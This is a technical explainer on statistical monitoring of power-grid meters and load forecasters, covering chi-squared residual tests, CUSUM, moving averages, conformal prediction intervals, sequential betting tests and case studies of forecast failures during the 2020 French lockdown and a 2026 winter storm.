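Grid state estimation commonly uses a static version of this test. Instead of predicting from the previous step, the program compares many meters that read the same grid at the same moment. It assumes $y = Hx + e$, where $x$ holds the unknown quantities, $H$ relates them to the meters, and the meter errors $e$ have covariance $R$. The weighted least-squares estimate and its residual are

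$$\hat x = (H^{\top}R^{-1}H)^{-1}H^{\top}R^{-1}y, \qquad r = y - H\hat x$$

Power flows in an alternating-current grid depend nonlinearly on voltages, so the program repeats this calculation with an updated $H$ until the estimate stops changing.

The statistic for detecting bad data is $J = r^{\top}R^{-1}r$. It follows a chi-squared distribution too, but the degrees of freedom are the number of meters minus the number of unknowns, because the estimate has already used up part of the information. A large $J$ shows that the meters disagree without identifying the faulty one. For that, the program needs the covariance of the residuals,

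$$\Omega = R - H(H^{\top}R^{-1}H)^{-1}H^{\top}$$

and divides each residual by its own normal spread:

$$r_i^{N} = \frac{|r_i|}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}}}$$

The meter with the largest normalised residual is the suspect. The program removes it, estimates again, and repeats the test.

A small substation illustrates the calculation. One incoming line feeds two outgoing lines, A and B, which carry 60 and 40 MW. Each outgoing line has one meter, and the incoming line has two. All four meters have errors with a spread of 1 MW. The first incoming meter develops a fault and reads 106 MW. For simplicity, the other three show the true values.

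| Meter | Reading (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 60 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| Line B | 40 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| Incoming, first | 106 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Incoming, second | 100 | −2.4 | 3.1 |

Four meters and two unknowns leave two degrees of freedom, so the 1 percent threshold is 9.21. $J$ is 21.6, and the monitor raises an alarm. The error affects every residual, and the healthy second meter's residual exceeds three standard deviations, so an engineer who rejected every meter above three would discard a good one. The faulty meter still has the largest residual, measured in standard deviations.

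If the 6 MW error is on line A instead, $J$ is 14.4 and the alarm still sounds, but lines A and B tie at 3.8. The incoming meters check only the sum of the two lines, so no calculation can show which one has the error. If both incoming meters fail, the remaining residuals are always zero, so the test depends on redundancy. It also assumes that errors are unrelated, so someone who alters several readings consistently can defeat it.

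The same calculation can include a learned forecast as an extra, imprecise meter reading. The forecast's normalised residual then measures how well it agrees with the other grid measurements, although a forecast with a spread of 100 MW adds little where good meters already exist.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum test, CUSUM, addresses the weakness that the stuck gauge exposed. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. In the form that Murguia and Ruths use, the monitor adds up the chi-squared statistic over time:

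$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b)$$

The test raises an alarm when the sum $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then resets the sum to zero. A fixed bias $b$ is subtracted at each step so that the sum falls back when nothing is wrong. Since $z$ averages $m$ in normal operation, $b$ has to be larger than $m$. Murguia and Ruths prove that the sum then stays bounded in the mean-square sense, even without resets. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors ($m = 3$), the sum stayed bounded with $b$ 5 percent above $m$ and grew without limit with $b$ 5 percent below it. Setting $b$ just above $m$ gives the most sensitive test, but small errors in the assumed noise can then make the sum grow even when there is no fault, while a large $b$ makes the test less likely to detect small faults.

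The threshold is harder to set than in the chi-squared test, because no exact formula links it to the false-alarm rate. Murguia and Ruths use an approximation that Brook and Evans published in 1972. It divides the range from 0 to $\tau$ into $N$ narrow bands and treats the band that contains $S_k$ as the state of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. The chi-squared distribution gives the probability of moving from each band to every other band or past the threshold. If the matrix $\mathcal{R}$ holds the probabilities of moving among the bands, the expected numbers of steps to an alarm are

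$$\mu = (I-\mathcal{R})^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

The first entry, $\mu_1$, is the average time to a false alarm when the sum starts at zero, so the false-alarm rate is $1/\mu_1$. The engineer then uses bisection to find the value of $\tau$ that gives the desired rate.

In the reactor simulation, the method gave these results:

| Bias $b$ | Threshold for 10% | Simulated rate | Threshold for 2% | Simulated rate |
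|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 3.96 | 9.0% | 12.32 | 2.0% |
| 3.45 | 3.37 | 8.9% | 10.03 | 1.8% |
| 6.00 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 4.10 | 2.0% |

When Murguia and Ruths aimed for a false alarm rate of 25 percent, the simulated rate was only about 20 percent, likely because their procedure spends one step resetting the sum after an alarm, so an average interval of four steps becomes five. The extra step matters little when alarms are rare. With $b = 6$ and a 10 percent target, the test has almost no memory of earlier values. A single $z$ above 6.25 triggers an alarm even when the sum is at zero, and 6.25 is also the threshold of the ordinary chi-squared test at 10 percent. The lowest rate in the table, 2 percent, would still mean 29 false alarms a day at one test a minute. A water utility would need a much higher threshold, where the calculation relies on the far tail of the noise distribution, which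 engineers know least well.

For the stuck gauge, setting $b = 2$ and $\tau = 20$ would give a false alarm roughly once every three to four weeks if the noise assumptions hold. In the first minutes after the gauge sticks, the sum stays at zero because $z$ is still below 2. As $z$ approaches 4, the sum grows by almost 2 a minute. It passes 20 about 19 minutes after the fault began, which leaves about 80 minutes before the tank overflows.

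### A forecaster that is always 100 MW off

Squaring a residual discards its sign, which is useful evidence when a fault pushes every error the same way. For a single series such as the load forecaster's hourly errors $e_k$, the usual CUSUM keeps the sign and runs two sums, one for each direction:

$$C_k^{+} = \max(0,\; C_{k-1}^{+} + e_k - 50), \qquad C_k^{-} = \max(0,\; C_{k-1}^{-} - e_k - 50)$$

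The monitor raises an alarm when either sum passes 500 MW. The 50 MW it subtracts each hour is the allowance, which has the same role as $b$.

Suppose the region's load has grown and the forecast is now 100 MW too low on average. Nine successive errors might be 130, 20, 210, 90, −30, 160, 140, 70 and 180 MW. None is close to a 300 MW limit. The upper sum takes the values 80, 50, 210, 250, 170, 280, 370 and 390, then reaches 520 in the ninth hour and triggers the alarm.

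If the errors follow a bell curve with a lasting bias of 100 MW, each has a 2.28 percent chance of exceeding 300 MW in either direction, so the single-error limit takes 44 hours on average to detect the bias. One time in ten, it takes more than 100 hours. The documentation of SAS, a statistics package, tabulates average delays for a two-sided CUSUM with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five. An alarm takes an average of 10.38 samples after a shift of one standard deviation and 465.44 when nothing is wrong. In the example, these are about 10 hours to detect the bias and 19 days between false alarms. The 300 MW limit has a false alarm rate of 0.27 percent, which is an average of one false alarm every 370 hours, or about 15 days. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the same figure.

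The CUSUM therefore detects the bias four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. The single-error limit would have to rise to 307 MW to match the CUSUM's 465 hours between false alarms, and its average delay would then rise to 52 hours. The comparison depends on the size of the bias, as the table below shows. The CUSUM column comes from SAS's table, and the single-error column is calculated from the normal distribution.

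| Lasting bias (MW) | Hours to alarm, 300 MW limit | Hours to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 25 | 281 | 139 |
| 50 | 155 | 38 |
| 100 | 44 | 10 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The two methods are about equally fast at 250 MW, and the single limit is faster above that. Bourazas (2026) notes in a university lecture, *Statistical Process Control*, that engineers often run both together, which covers both abrupt and slow faults. Running both also produces more false alarms than running either alone, so each needs a somewhat higher threshold.

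The CUSUM also helps to date the fault. Bourazas estimates that the fault began at the step after the sum was last zero. If the weather feed changed at that hour, an engineer can check it first. The alarm does not prove that the errors are biased, though, because an increase in their variance can also trigger it. In Bourazas's example of a one-sided CUSUM with 200 samples between false alarms, doubling the standard deviation without moving the mean cuts that interval to about 15 samples.

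### The likelihood test behind CUSUM, and a moving average

The choice of half the expected bias as the allowance comes from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each observation, this test compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 100 MW, and a choice between no bias and a bias of 100 MW, the logarithm of the ratio is

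$$\log\Lambda_n = \frac{100}{100^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(e_k - 50)$$

The 50 is the midpoint between the two hypotheses, so an error above it counts as evidence for the bias and an error below it counts as evidence against. The test stops when the sum crosses either an upper limit, which indicates a fault, or a lower limit, which indicates no fault. For given probabilities of a false alarm and a missed fault, this test needs the fewest observations on average.

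A runtime monitor must keep testing even when it finds no fault, because one may begin later. CUSUM therefore restarts the test whenever the sum would fall below zero. The 500 MW threshold corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of 5, at which the data since the last restart are about 148 times as probable under the bias as without it. Bourazas reports that Moustakides proved in 1986 that a CUSUM with this allowance detects the chosen shift faster than any other chart with the same interval between false alarms. The proof applies only to independent errors and the one shift for which the engineer tuned the test. For unknown faults or a deliberate attack, nobody can specify the second hypothesis, so Murguia and Ruths accumulate $z$ instead of a likelihood ratio.

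The exponentially weighted moving average is another way to give a test memory. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* gives the recursion, here for forecast errors:

$$E_k = \lambda e_k + (1-\lambda)E_{k-1}$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and older errors count for progressively less. Once the average has run for a while, its standard deviation is that of a single error times $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, and the limits in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* follow from this. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 100 MW in the errors becomes 23 MW in the average, and a limit of three standard deviations is 69 MW. A lasting bias of 100 MW lifts the expected value of the average past that limit after about 11 hours, a delay close to the CUSUM's. A plain average over the last 19 hours has the same long-run limits.

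Operators can read the average directly as the forecaster's recent bias in megawatts, but it responds slowly when the errors change sign. If the errors have been running at −50 MW for some time and a fault shifts them to +100 MW, the average must rise to zero before it can show the new bias. The CUSUM's upper sum avoids this delay because it never starts below zero.

### When the promised rates fail

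The figures so far assume that successive errors are independent. Load-forecast errors often aren't, because a temperature forecast that is wrong at noon is usually still wrong at one o'clock. Bourazas considers a one-sided CUSUM designed for 200 samples between false alarms. If each error carries over half of the previous one, the interval shrinks to 38 samples. If it carries over half with the opposite sign, the interval grows to 743, and the test becomes slow to detect real faults.

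The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to the errors from normal operation and test what that model fails to predict. For the load forecaster with a carry-over of one half, the monitor would test

$$w_k = e_k - 0.5\,e_{k-1}$$

These values are independent again, so the published tables apply. But the subtraction also halves any lasting bias, so a 100 MW fault leaves only 50 MW in $w$, whose spread is 87 MW. With the allowance and threshold rescaled to that spread, the average delay rises from about 10 hours to about 28, so the 10-hour figure should count as a best case. Murguia and Ruths describe the corresponding remedy for Kalman filters, which adds the noise dynamics to the plant model so that the filter predicts the carry-over.

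Changes in operating mode also make the expected false alarm rate wrong. Suppose the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 60 MW at night and 128 MW by day, which still gives 100 MW over all hours. A 300 MW limit now produces about 84 false alarms a year instead of 24, nearly all of them by day. At night the limit is five standard deviations away, so a 100 MW bias almost never triggers an alarm. The monitor can correct for this by dividing each error by the standard deviation for its hour and season. In a pump station, the noise may change when a second pump starts, so the filter needs a set of noise values for each mode. Engineers can also suspend the test for a few minutes around a switch, but the test will then miss any fault in that window.

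The false-alarm rate is sensitive to errors in the assumed noise. With two sensors and a threshold of 9.21, the rate is 1 percent when $\Sigma$ is correct. It rises to 4.1 percent if the residuals are 20 percent wider than $\Sigma$ implies, and falls to 0.08 percent if they are 20 percent narrower. In the narrower case, the test also loses much of its power without any obvious sign.

A wrong plant model gives the residuals a nonzero mean. If the tank's inflow meter reads 5 percent high at 360 cubic metres an hour, the filter overpredicts the rise in level by 0.3 cm every minute. The residual settles around −1.4 cm, or 0.6 standard deviations below zero, and the average of $z$ rises from 1 to 1.36. A CUSUM with $b = 1.2$ would then drift upwards and raise an alarm every hour or two, even though only the meter's calibration is wrong. With $b = 2$ it would still return to zero, but it would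 raise false alarms more often than planned.

Engineers usually set $\Sigma$, $b$ and the thresholds from residuals recorded in every mode and season, rather than from data sheets. They can also have the filter estimate the meter's offset. This removes the constant error, but the estimate can also absorb a real fault that grows slowly, such as a leak.

### Tracking the grid's parameters instead

Du, Wang and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, estimate a plant model continuously instead of requiring an accurate one in advance. They monitor automatic generation control, the system that adjusts power plants so that the grid's frequency and the power exchanged between areas return to their scheduled values. Their method uses the frequency, the flow on the lines between areas, and the command to the generators, and it doesn't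 need to measure load.

These signals fluctuate around an equilibrium and return to it after a disturbance. Du and colleagues describe this with the equation

$$dx_t = A(x_t - \mu)\,dt + S\,dW_t$$

where $\mu$ is the equilibrium, $dW_t$ is random noise, $S$ scales that noise, and the matrix $A$ contains the physical and control relations. One entry, for example, links the difference in frequency between two areas to the change in the flow between them. At each step, the monitor estimates $A$ from the last 300 samples by maximum likelihood, which amounts to regressing each sample on the one before. It then compares selected entries with their average over the last 3,000 estimates. An entry more than four standard deviations from its average raises an alarm. A false frequency reading doesn't follow the grid's physics, so it shifts the estimated entries even while every reading stays within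 its limits.

In simulations of a two-area grid, Du and colleagues compared this monitor with an unknown-input observer and an autoencoder. The observer is a relative of the Kalman filter whose residual does not depend on the unmeasured load. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and reproduces abnormal data badly. The researchers set all three monitors to a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, then changed the load without any attack.

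| Load condition | Parameter tracking | Observer | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Average load 100 MW higher in one area | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Average load 100 MW higher in both | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Fluctuations doubled in one area | 0.7% | 1.5% | 42.8% |
| Fluctuations doubled in both | 1.2% | 3.7% | 59.4% |

The neural network, trained on one load pattern, became useless under another. This is an extreme case of the problem of changing modes, and it supports using residuals with physical structure. The parameter estimates held steady partly because their limits move with recent data.

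The results on speed are more mixed. When a false ramp slowly raised one area's frequency reading, the observer raised the alarm after 2.0 seconds, parameter tracking after 2.6 and the autoencoder after 7.6. Without detection, the true frequency would have fallen to 59.5 Hz after about a minute, low enough to trigger automatic disconnection of customers. With the same false ramp on both areas' readings, the observer missed the attack, parameter tracking took 25.8 seconds and the autoencoder took 45. Equal ramps cancel in the frequency difference between the areas, which may explain why parameter tracking took ten times as long. Du and colleagues conclude that their method beats the others in both accuracy and speed, which is too broad because the observer was faster on the single ramp.

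They also report that parameter tracking detected attacks faster than a Kalman filter with a CUSUM on a three-area grid. The Kalman filter used a mismatched estimate of the measurement noise, and they acknowledge that it could do better with the correct one. Operators never know the noise exactly, so some mismatch is realistic, but the gap between the two methods depends on how large a mismatch the experimenters choose. In 125 combinations of load changes on this grid, parameter tracking detected every simulated attack within 2.4 seconds. Without an attack, it raised a false alarm in three of the 125.

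The estimates stayed accurate when Du and colleagues cut the grid's inertia, its resistance to changes in frequency, to 40 percent of normal, but failed at about 15 percent, where the grid itself was close to instability. The method needs a lot of computation for a small device. Its alarm limits follow the last 3,000 estimates, so a slow enough change could shift them with it. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is high for this use because an alarm that no grid fault explains switches all generators to local control. All of these results come from simulation.

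Several of the tracked entries contain the controller's gain, the fixed factor by which it turns an error into a command. This suits conventional generation control, but a learned controller may respond strongly in one state and weakly in another, so the estimated gain could change even without a fault. The entry for the lines between areas depends only on the grid, so a monitor could still track it with a learned controller.

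## Monitoring forecasters through their errors and prediction intervals

A monitor that tracks a grid's parameters can run a test within seconds, but the actual value for a day-ahead load forecast can arrive more than 30 hours after the forecast is made.

Until then, a monitor can test only whether the forecast is consistent with other information. It can check the inputs, compare the forecast with a simpler model's, and compare successive forecasts of the same hour. If the forecast for 6 p.m. tomorrow jumps from 8,000 to 8,700 MW between two runs and the temperature forecast has hardly changed, one of the runs is probably faulty. These checks don't measure accuracy, since two runs that share a wrong input can still agree.

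The actual values then arrive hour by hour. If a day-ahead forecast is 400 MW too low at one in the morning, operators still have most of a day to prepare for the evening peak. The monitor should keep a separate record of errors for each lead time, because a forecast made three hours ahead is normally more accurate than one made the day before. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, publishes its average error for each month at three hours, six hours and one day ahead.

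### Bias, spread and a benchmark

The mean signed error is the average of actual load minus forecast. It shows bias, but positive and negative errors cancel in it, so it does not show how far a typical forecast misses. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the root mean square error (RMSE) measure the size of the errors:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_t-f_t}{y_t}\right|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-f_t)^2}$$

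Both mix bias with spread. For the invented forecaster at a load of 8,000 MW, two different faults give the same MAPE:

| Condition | Mean signed error | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 MW | 100 MW | 1.0% |
| Constant bias of 100 MW | 100 MW | 141 MW | 1.5% |
| Standard deviation rises to 146 MW | 0 MW | 146 MW | 1.5% |

An engineer can correct the bias by adding 100 MW to every forecast, but the wider spread has no fix that simple. Engineers need the signed error to tell the two cases apart.

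MAPE also depends on the size of the load. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, tested a simple time-series model (ARIMA) that predicts load from its own recent values. From the autumn and winter before lockdown to the first month of lockdown, the model's MAPE rose from 4.10 to 5.44 percent, while its RMSE fell from 3,341 to 3,248 MW. The load had fallen, so errors of similar size in megawatts made up a larger share of it.

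An engineer can tell whether a period was hard to forecast or the forecaster was poor by dividing the forecaster's mean absolute error by that of a simple benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is last week's load corrected for temperature, and the ratio is normally 0.67. If a storm doubles both errors, the ratio stays at 0.67. If only the forecaster's errors double, it rises to 1.33, and operators would do better with the benchmark. Around public holidays, the benchmark is so poor that even a faulty forecaster has a low ratio.

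### Conformal prediction

Operators who decide how much reserve to hold need a range as well as a single figure. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value a stated share of the time. Conformal prediction sets the interval from past errors without assuming their distribution. For a 90 percent interval from 200 errors, the steps are:

1. Fit the forecaster on older data, and keep 200 later hours out of the fitting.
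2. Forecast those 200 hours and record the absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and call the 181st $q$.
4. For each new forecast $f$, report the interval from $f-q$ to $f+q$.

The rank is 201 times 0.9, rounded up to 181. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MW, $q$ will be near 164 MW, so a forecast of 8,000 MW has a range of about 7,836 to 8,164 MW.

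The method works if the 200 old errors and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 201 is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201. Leaving ties aside, the interval contains the actual load exactly when that rank is 181 or lower, so

$$\Pr(\text{actual load inside the interval}) = \frac{181}{201} \approx 90.05\%$$

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a version of the prediction interval that uses the 180th smallest error, which gives coverage of 180/201, or 89.6 percent. This coverage does not depend on the quality of the forecaster, because a poor forecaster has a wider interval.

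However, the 90 percent is an average over all hours, and the basic method gives every hour an interval of the same width, as *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) points out. With the night and day spreads of 60 and 128 MW used earlier, an interval of ±166 MW covers 90 percent of hours overall but misses 19 percent of daytime hours and fewer than 1 percent of nighttime hours. To vary the width by hour, engineers can again divide each error by the usual spread for its hour, compute $q$ from these scaled errors, and multiply $q$ by the usual spread for the hour being forecast.

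*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes a test of such scaling by Kath and Ziel. Their 90 percent conformal intervals for electricity prices covered between 89.5 and 90.3 percent of actual values. Quantile regression averaging, which combines several forecasts, covered only 80.9 percent. The conformal intervals were also wider, and any comparison must account for width because a wide enough interval can reach any coverage.

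Absolute errors also don't show how many misses fall above the interval and how many fall below it. An operator who fears shortages more than surpluses can instead sort the signed errors and set the upper and lower limits separately.

### Adjusting the interval after each hit or miss

Load errors are not exchangeable, because they carry over from one hour to the next and April's may be a poor guide to August's. Gibbs and Candès therefore replace the fixed 10 percent with a working level $\alpha_t$, which changes after every hour:

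$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the actual value fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The paper's experiments use a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005. A miss lowers the level by 0.0045, so the next interval uses a larger past error and is wider. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits undo one miss. For the invented forecaster, ten misses in a row lower the level from 0.1 to 0.055 and widen the interval from ±164 to about ±192 MW. After 23 misses in a row, the level is below zero and the interval becomes infinitely wide.

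An infinite interval can't miss, which keeps the level from falling much further. This yields a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data. With these settings, the share of misses over $T$ hours differs from 10 percent by at most

$$\frac{0.9+\gamma}{T\gamma} = \frac{181}{T}$$

The bound is 2.1 percentage points over a year of 8,760 hours but 90 percentage points over 200 hours, so it is too loose to be useful for a single bad week. With a larger $\gamma$, the intervals adjust faster but their width fluctuates more.

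Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. During the 2008 financial crisis, fixed intervals failed to cover the volatility of the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed about as close to 90 percent as it would if misses were random and independent. They show only four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method had clearly failed on them, so the results show that adaptation can correct such failures but not how often fixed intervals fail.

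Later work has focused on the width of the intervals. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six adaptive methods on 2,000 half-hourly values of electricity demand in New South Wales from the 1990s. The longest run of misses ranged from one to seven, depending on the method. One method had an ordinary median width but an infinite average width, so at least one of its intervals would have given operators no information. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) reports that a weighted combination of several adaptive methods produced narrower intervals for electricity demand in Ordos, China, with coverage still close to 90 percent.

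Adaptive intervals make coverage less useful for monitoring. If the forecaster's errors double, the interval widens until it again contains the actual value in about 90 percent of hours, and a coverage test then shows no problem. The engineer can monitor the interval's width in megawatts instead, or keep a fixed interval alongside the adaptive one only for testing.

### Turning coverage into an alarm

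With a fixed 90 percent interval, 20 of every 200 hours should fall outside. If misses are independent, the standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 4.2$$

A count of 35 is 3.5 standard deviations above the expected count, and the chance of 35 or more is about 1 in 1,300. This is strong evidence that the intervals have become too narrow for the errors.

The calculation assumes a true miss rate of exactly 10 percent. When an engineer sets the interval from only 200 past errors, the true rate may well be 8 or 12 percent, depending on which errors were in the sample. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation to about 6.0 and the chance of 35 or more misses to about 1.4 percent. Using 2,000 past errors instead removes most of this increase.

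Misses also cluster, partly because a day-ahead forecaster produces 24 hourly values from one weather forecast, so 200 hours contain only about eight separate forecasts. Some hours of the day are also persistently worse than others. For renewable generation, *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that standard methods were far from their target coverage in the early morning and evening and gave intervals that were too narrow at peak hours. Suppose the overall miss rate is still 10 percent, but the chance of a miss right after another is 40 percent. Clustering alone then raises the standard deviation of the miss count to 6.0. Adding the sampling effect raises it above 7, which puts 35 misses only about two standard deviations above the expected 20. It is safer to base the threshold on the spread of miss counts across many past 200-hour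 blocks.

Counting misses above and below the interval separately helps distinguish bias from a wider spread of errors. A lasting bias of 100 MW puts about 52 of 200 actual values above the interval and one below. If the standard deviation rises to 146 MW without bias, the total is almost the same, but about 26 fall on each side. Too few misses are also a warning sign. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, one set of nominal 90 percent intervals for Singapore prices covered up to 99 percent of actual prices in some seasons. A grid operator with load intervals that wide would probably pay for reserve it didn't need.

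Coverage is a slow test for bias, because an outcome 1 MW outside the interval counts as much as one 1,000 MW outside. CUSUM detects the 100 MW bias in only about ten hours if the errors are independent. Coverage is the better check on whether the stated uncertainty is right.

### Tests that can be read at any time

An engineer who checks the coverage every morning has many chances to see a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this with simulated yes-or-no data. They calculated a lower limit for the true rate, which should be wrong 10 percent of the time. It was wrong about that often when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it after every new value, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10 percent. Dividing the permitted 10 percent among all the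 checks fixed this but made the test much weaker.

A test that works like a series of fair bets avoids the problem. Suppose the monitor starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after each miss, and multiplies it by 8/9 after each hit. If the miss rate is 10 percent, the expected multiplier is

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{9} = 1$$

so the stake does not grow on average. Ville's inequality, published in 1939, states that such a stake has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$. With an alarm at 100, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however often the engineer looks and however long the test runs. After 200 hours with 35 misses, the stake is $2^{35}(8/9)^{165} \approx 125$, and the monitor raises an alarm. With 34 misses it would be 55.

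Statisticians call such a stake an e-process, meaning that it is never negative and that, as long as nothing is wrong, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the test stops. This one is also Wald's likelihood ratio for a miss rate of 20 percent against one of 10 percent. The guarantee requires that the chance of a miss be at most 10 percent in every hour, whatever happened in earlier hours. Clustered misses violate this condition, so the test allows for repeated looks but not for dependence between misses.

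The stake also shrinks while the forecaster works well. After 1,000 ordinary hours it is typically about $10^{-16}$, and if the miss rate then doubles, the stake takes about 930 hours to reach 100. The usual remedy is to restart the bet, as CUSUM does. The guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one.

A conformal test martingale bets on the ranks of the errors, so it can respond to other changes besides a higher miss rate. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, rank each new error among all errors so far and divide the rank by their number. If the errors are exchangeable, the resulting values $p_n$ (with ties broken at random) are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor multiplies its stake by

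$$1+\epsilon\,(p_n-0.5), \qquad \epsilon \in \{-1,0,1\}$$

The method divides the stake among bets on low ranks, bets on high ranks and no bet, and shifts a small part of it between them at each step. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) gives the main reason for this approach, which is that standard CUSUM assumes that the distributions before and after the change are known.

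Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched the test data to red. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was between 55 and 156 wines for signed errors, depending on the model, and between 88 and 720 for absolute errors, so the sign is worth keeping here too. A version that ignored the predictions and measured only how unusual each wine's chemistry was needed 29 wines, but it would also raise alarms about changes that don't harm the forecasts. In some runs the stake eventually stopped growing, because the record contained so many red wines that they no longer looked unusual.

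Such a test would eventually raise a false alarm if applied directly to hourly load errors, because errors carry over from one hour to the next. An engineer would first need to remove this carry-over with a time-series model, or at least test each hour of the day as a separate series.

Podkopaev and Ramdas aim to ignore harmless changes. Their monitor calculates an upper limit $U$ for the average loss before deployment and, after each new value, a lower limit $L_t$ for the average loss since. It raises an alarm when

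$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the deterioration that the user will tolerate. The limits hold for all times at once, so repeated checks do not inflate the false-alarm rate. The method needs actual values, which may arrive late, and a loss with a known maximum. Counting a miss as 1 and a hit as 0 satisfies the second condition. In a test on photographs with simulated fog, they tolerated a 5-point drop in the coverage of an image classifier, and only the densest fog consistently set off the alarm.

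The average since deployment responds slowly to a late fault. If the miss rate is 10 percent for a year and then rises to 30 percent, the average takes about four months to pass 15 percent. Starting a new test at every step removes this delay, but if each test has a 1 percent chance of ever giving a false alarm, the guaranteed average time between false alarms is only 100 steps. Hourly monitoring would need a far smaller chance for each test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method detects larger faults sooner, with an expected delay that depends inversely on how much the loss has increased.

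### The lockdowns of spring 2020

Obst and colleagues at the electricity company EDF measured how load forecasters performed during the French lockdown, which was a severe test for them. EDF's main forecasting tool is a generalized additive model, which adds up separately fitted curves for the effects of temperature, season and other inputs. The researchers trained one on data from 2012 to August 2019 and compared it with several alternatives. The figures are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE).

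| Forecaster | September to mid-March | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA benchmark | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| Additive model, unadjusted | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Additive model with Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Same, with a break set at the lockdown | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Additive model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

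All the models predicted too much load at first. The additive model's error more than tripled, while the error of the benchmark, which only continues recent load, rose by a third. The ratio of the additive model's error to the benchmark's went from 0.34 to 0.89, so the additive model lost nearly all its advantage. Obst and colleagues used measured temperatures instead of forecasts, so bad weather forecasts cannot explain the increase.

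The Kalman filter multiplies each fitted curve by a factor and updates the factors as new loads arrive. It recovered much faster when the engineers supplied the date of the break, because the factors could then change abruptly. Most monitors would have detected errors of this size within a day or two. Deciding what to forecast next was harder, and knowing what had happened helped with that decision.

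One deliberately crude model treated every day as a Saturday, because French weekdays had begun to look like Saturdays. By itself it did worse than the unadjusted model, with an error of 6.09 percent in the first month, but its forecasts were too low while the others were too high. Adding it to the combination reduced the error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent.

*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) supplied a model with the lockdown dates after the fact. The model forecast drops in load of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, but even with these dates it had difficulty following the actual load, which fell sharply and then rebounded within months.

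### A winter storm and very large customers

In late January 2026, a winter storm brought PJM some of its highest peak loads ever. According to a summary on RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page, PJM officials said they had overestimated the load, with relatively high errors. Two months earlier, the error for hourly peaks had been just 1.17 percent. Extreme weather can thus lead to overestimates, the less obvious kind of error. A forecaster that extrapolates its cold-weather curve beyond the recorded range may overshoot if heaters are already running at full power or the storm closes businesses.

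Data centres change the load more permanently. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) reports that Dominion Energy, a utility based in Virginia, serves about 5 GW of data-centre load, or 15 to 20 percent of its system's demand, and that outside summer this load depends little on temperature. If a forecaster scales its response to weather with the total load, this growth makes it overreact to a cold day. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that weekly average peaks in Texas exceeded a record from 2023 for six weeks from late July 2026. A model trained only on earlier years would have had no examples of such loads.

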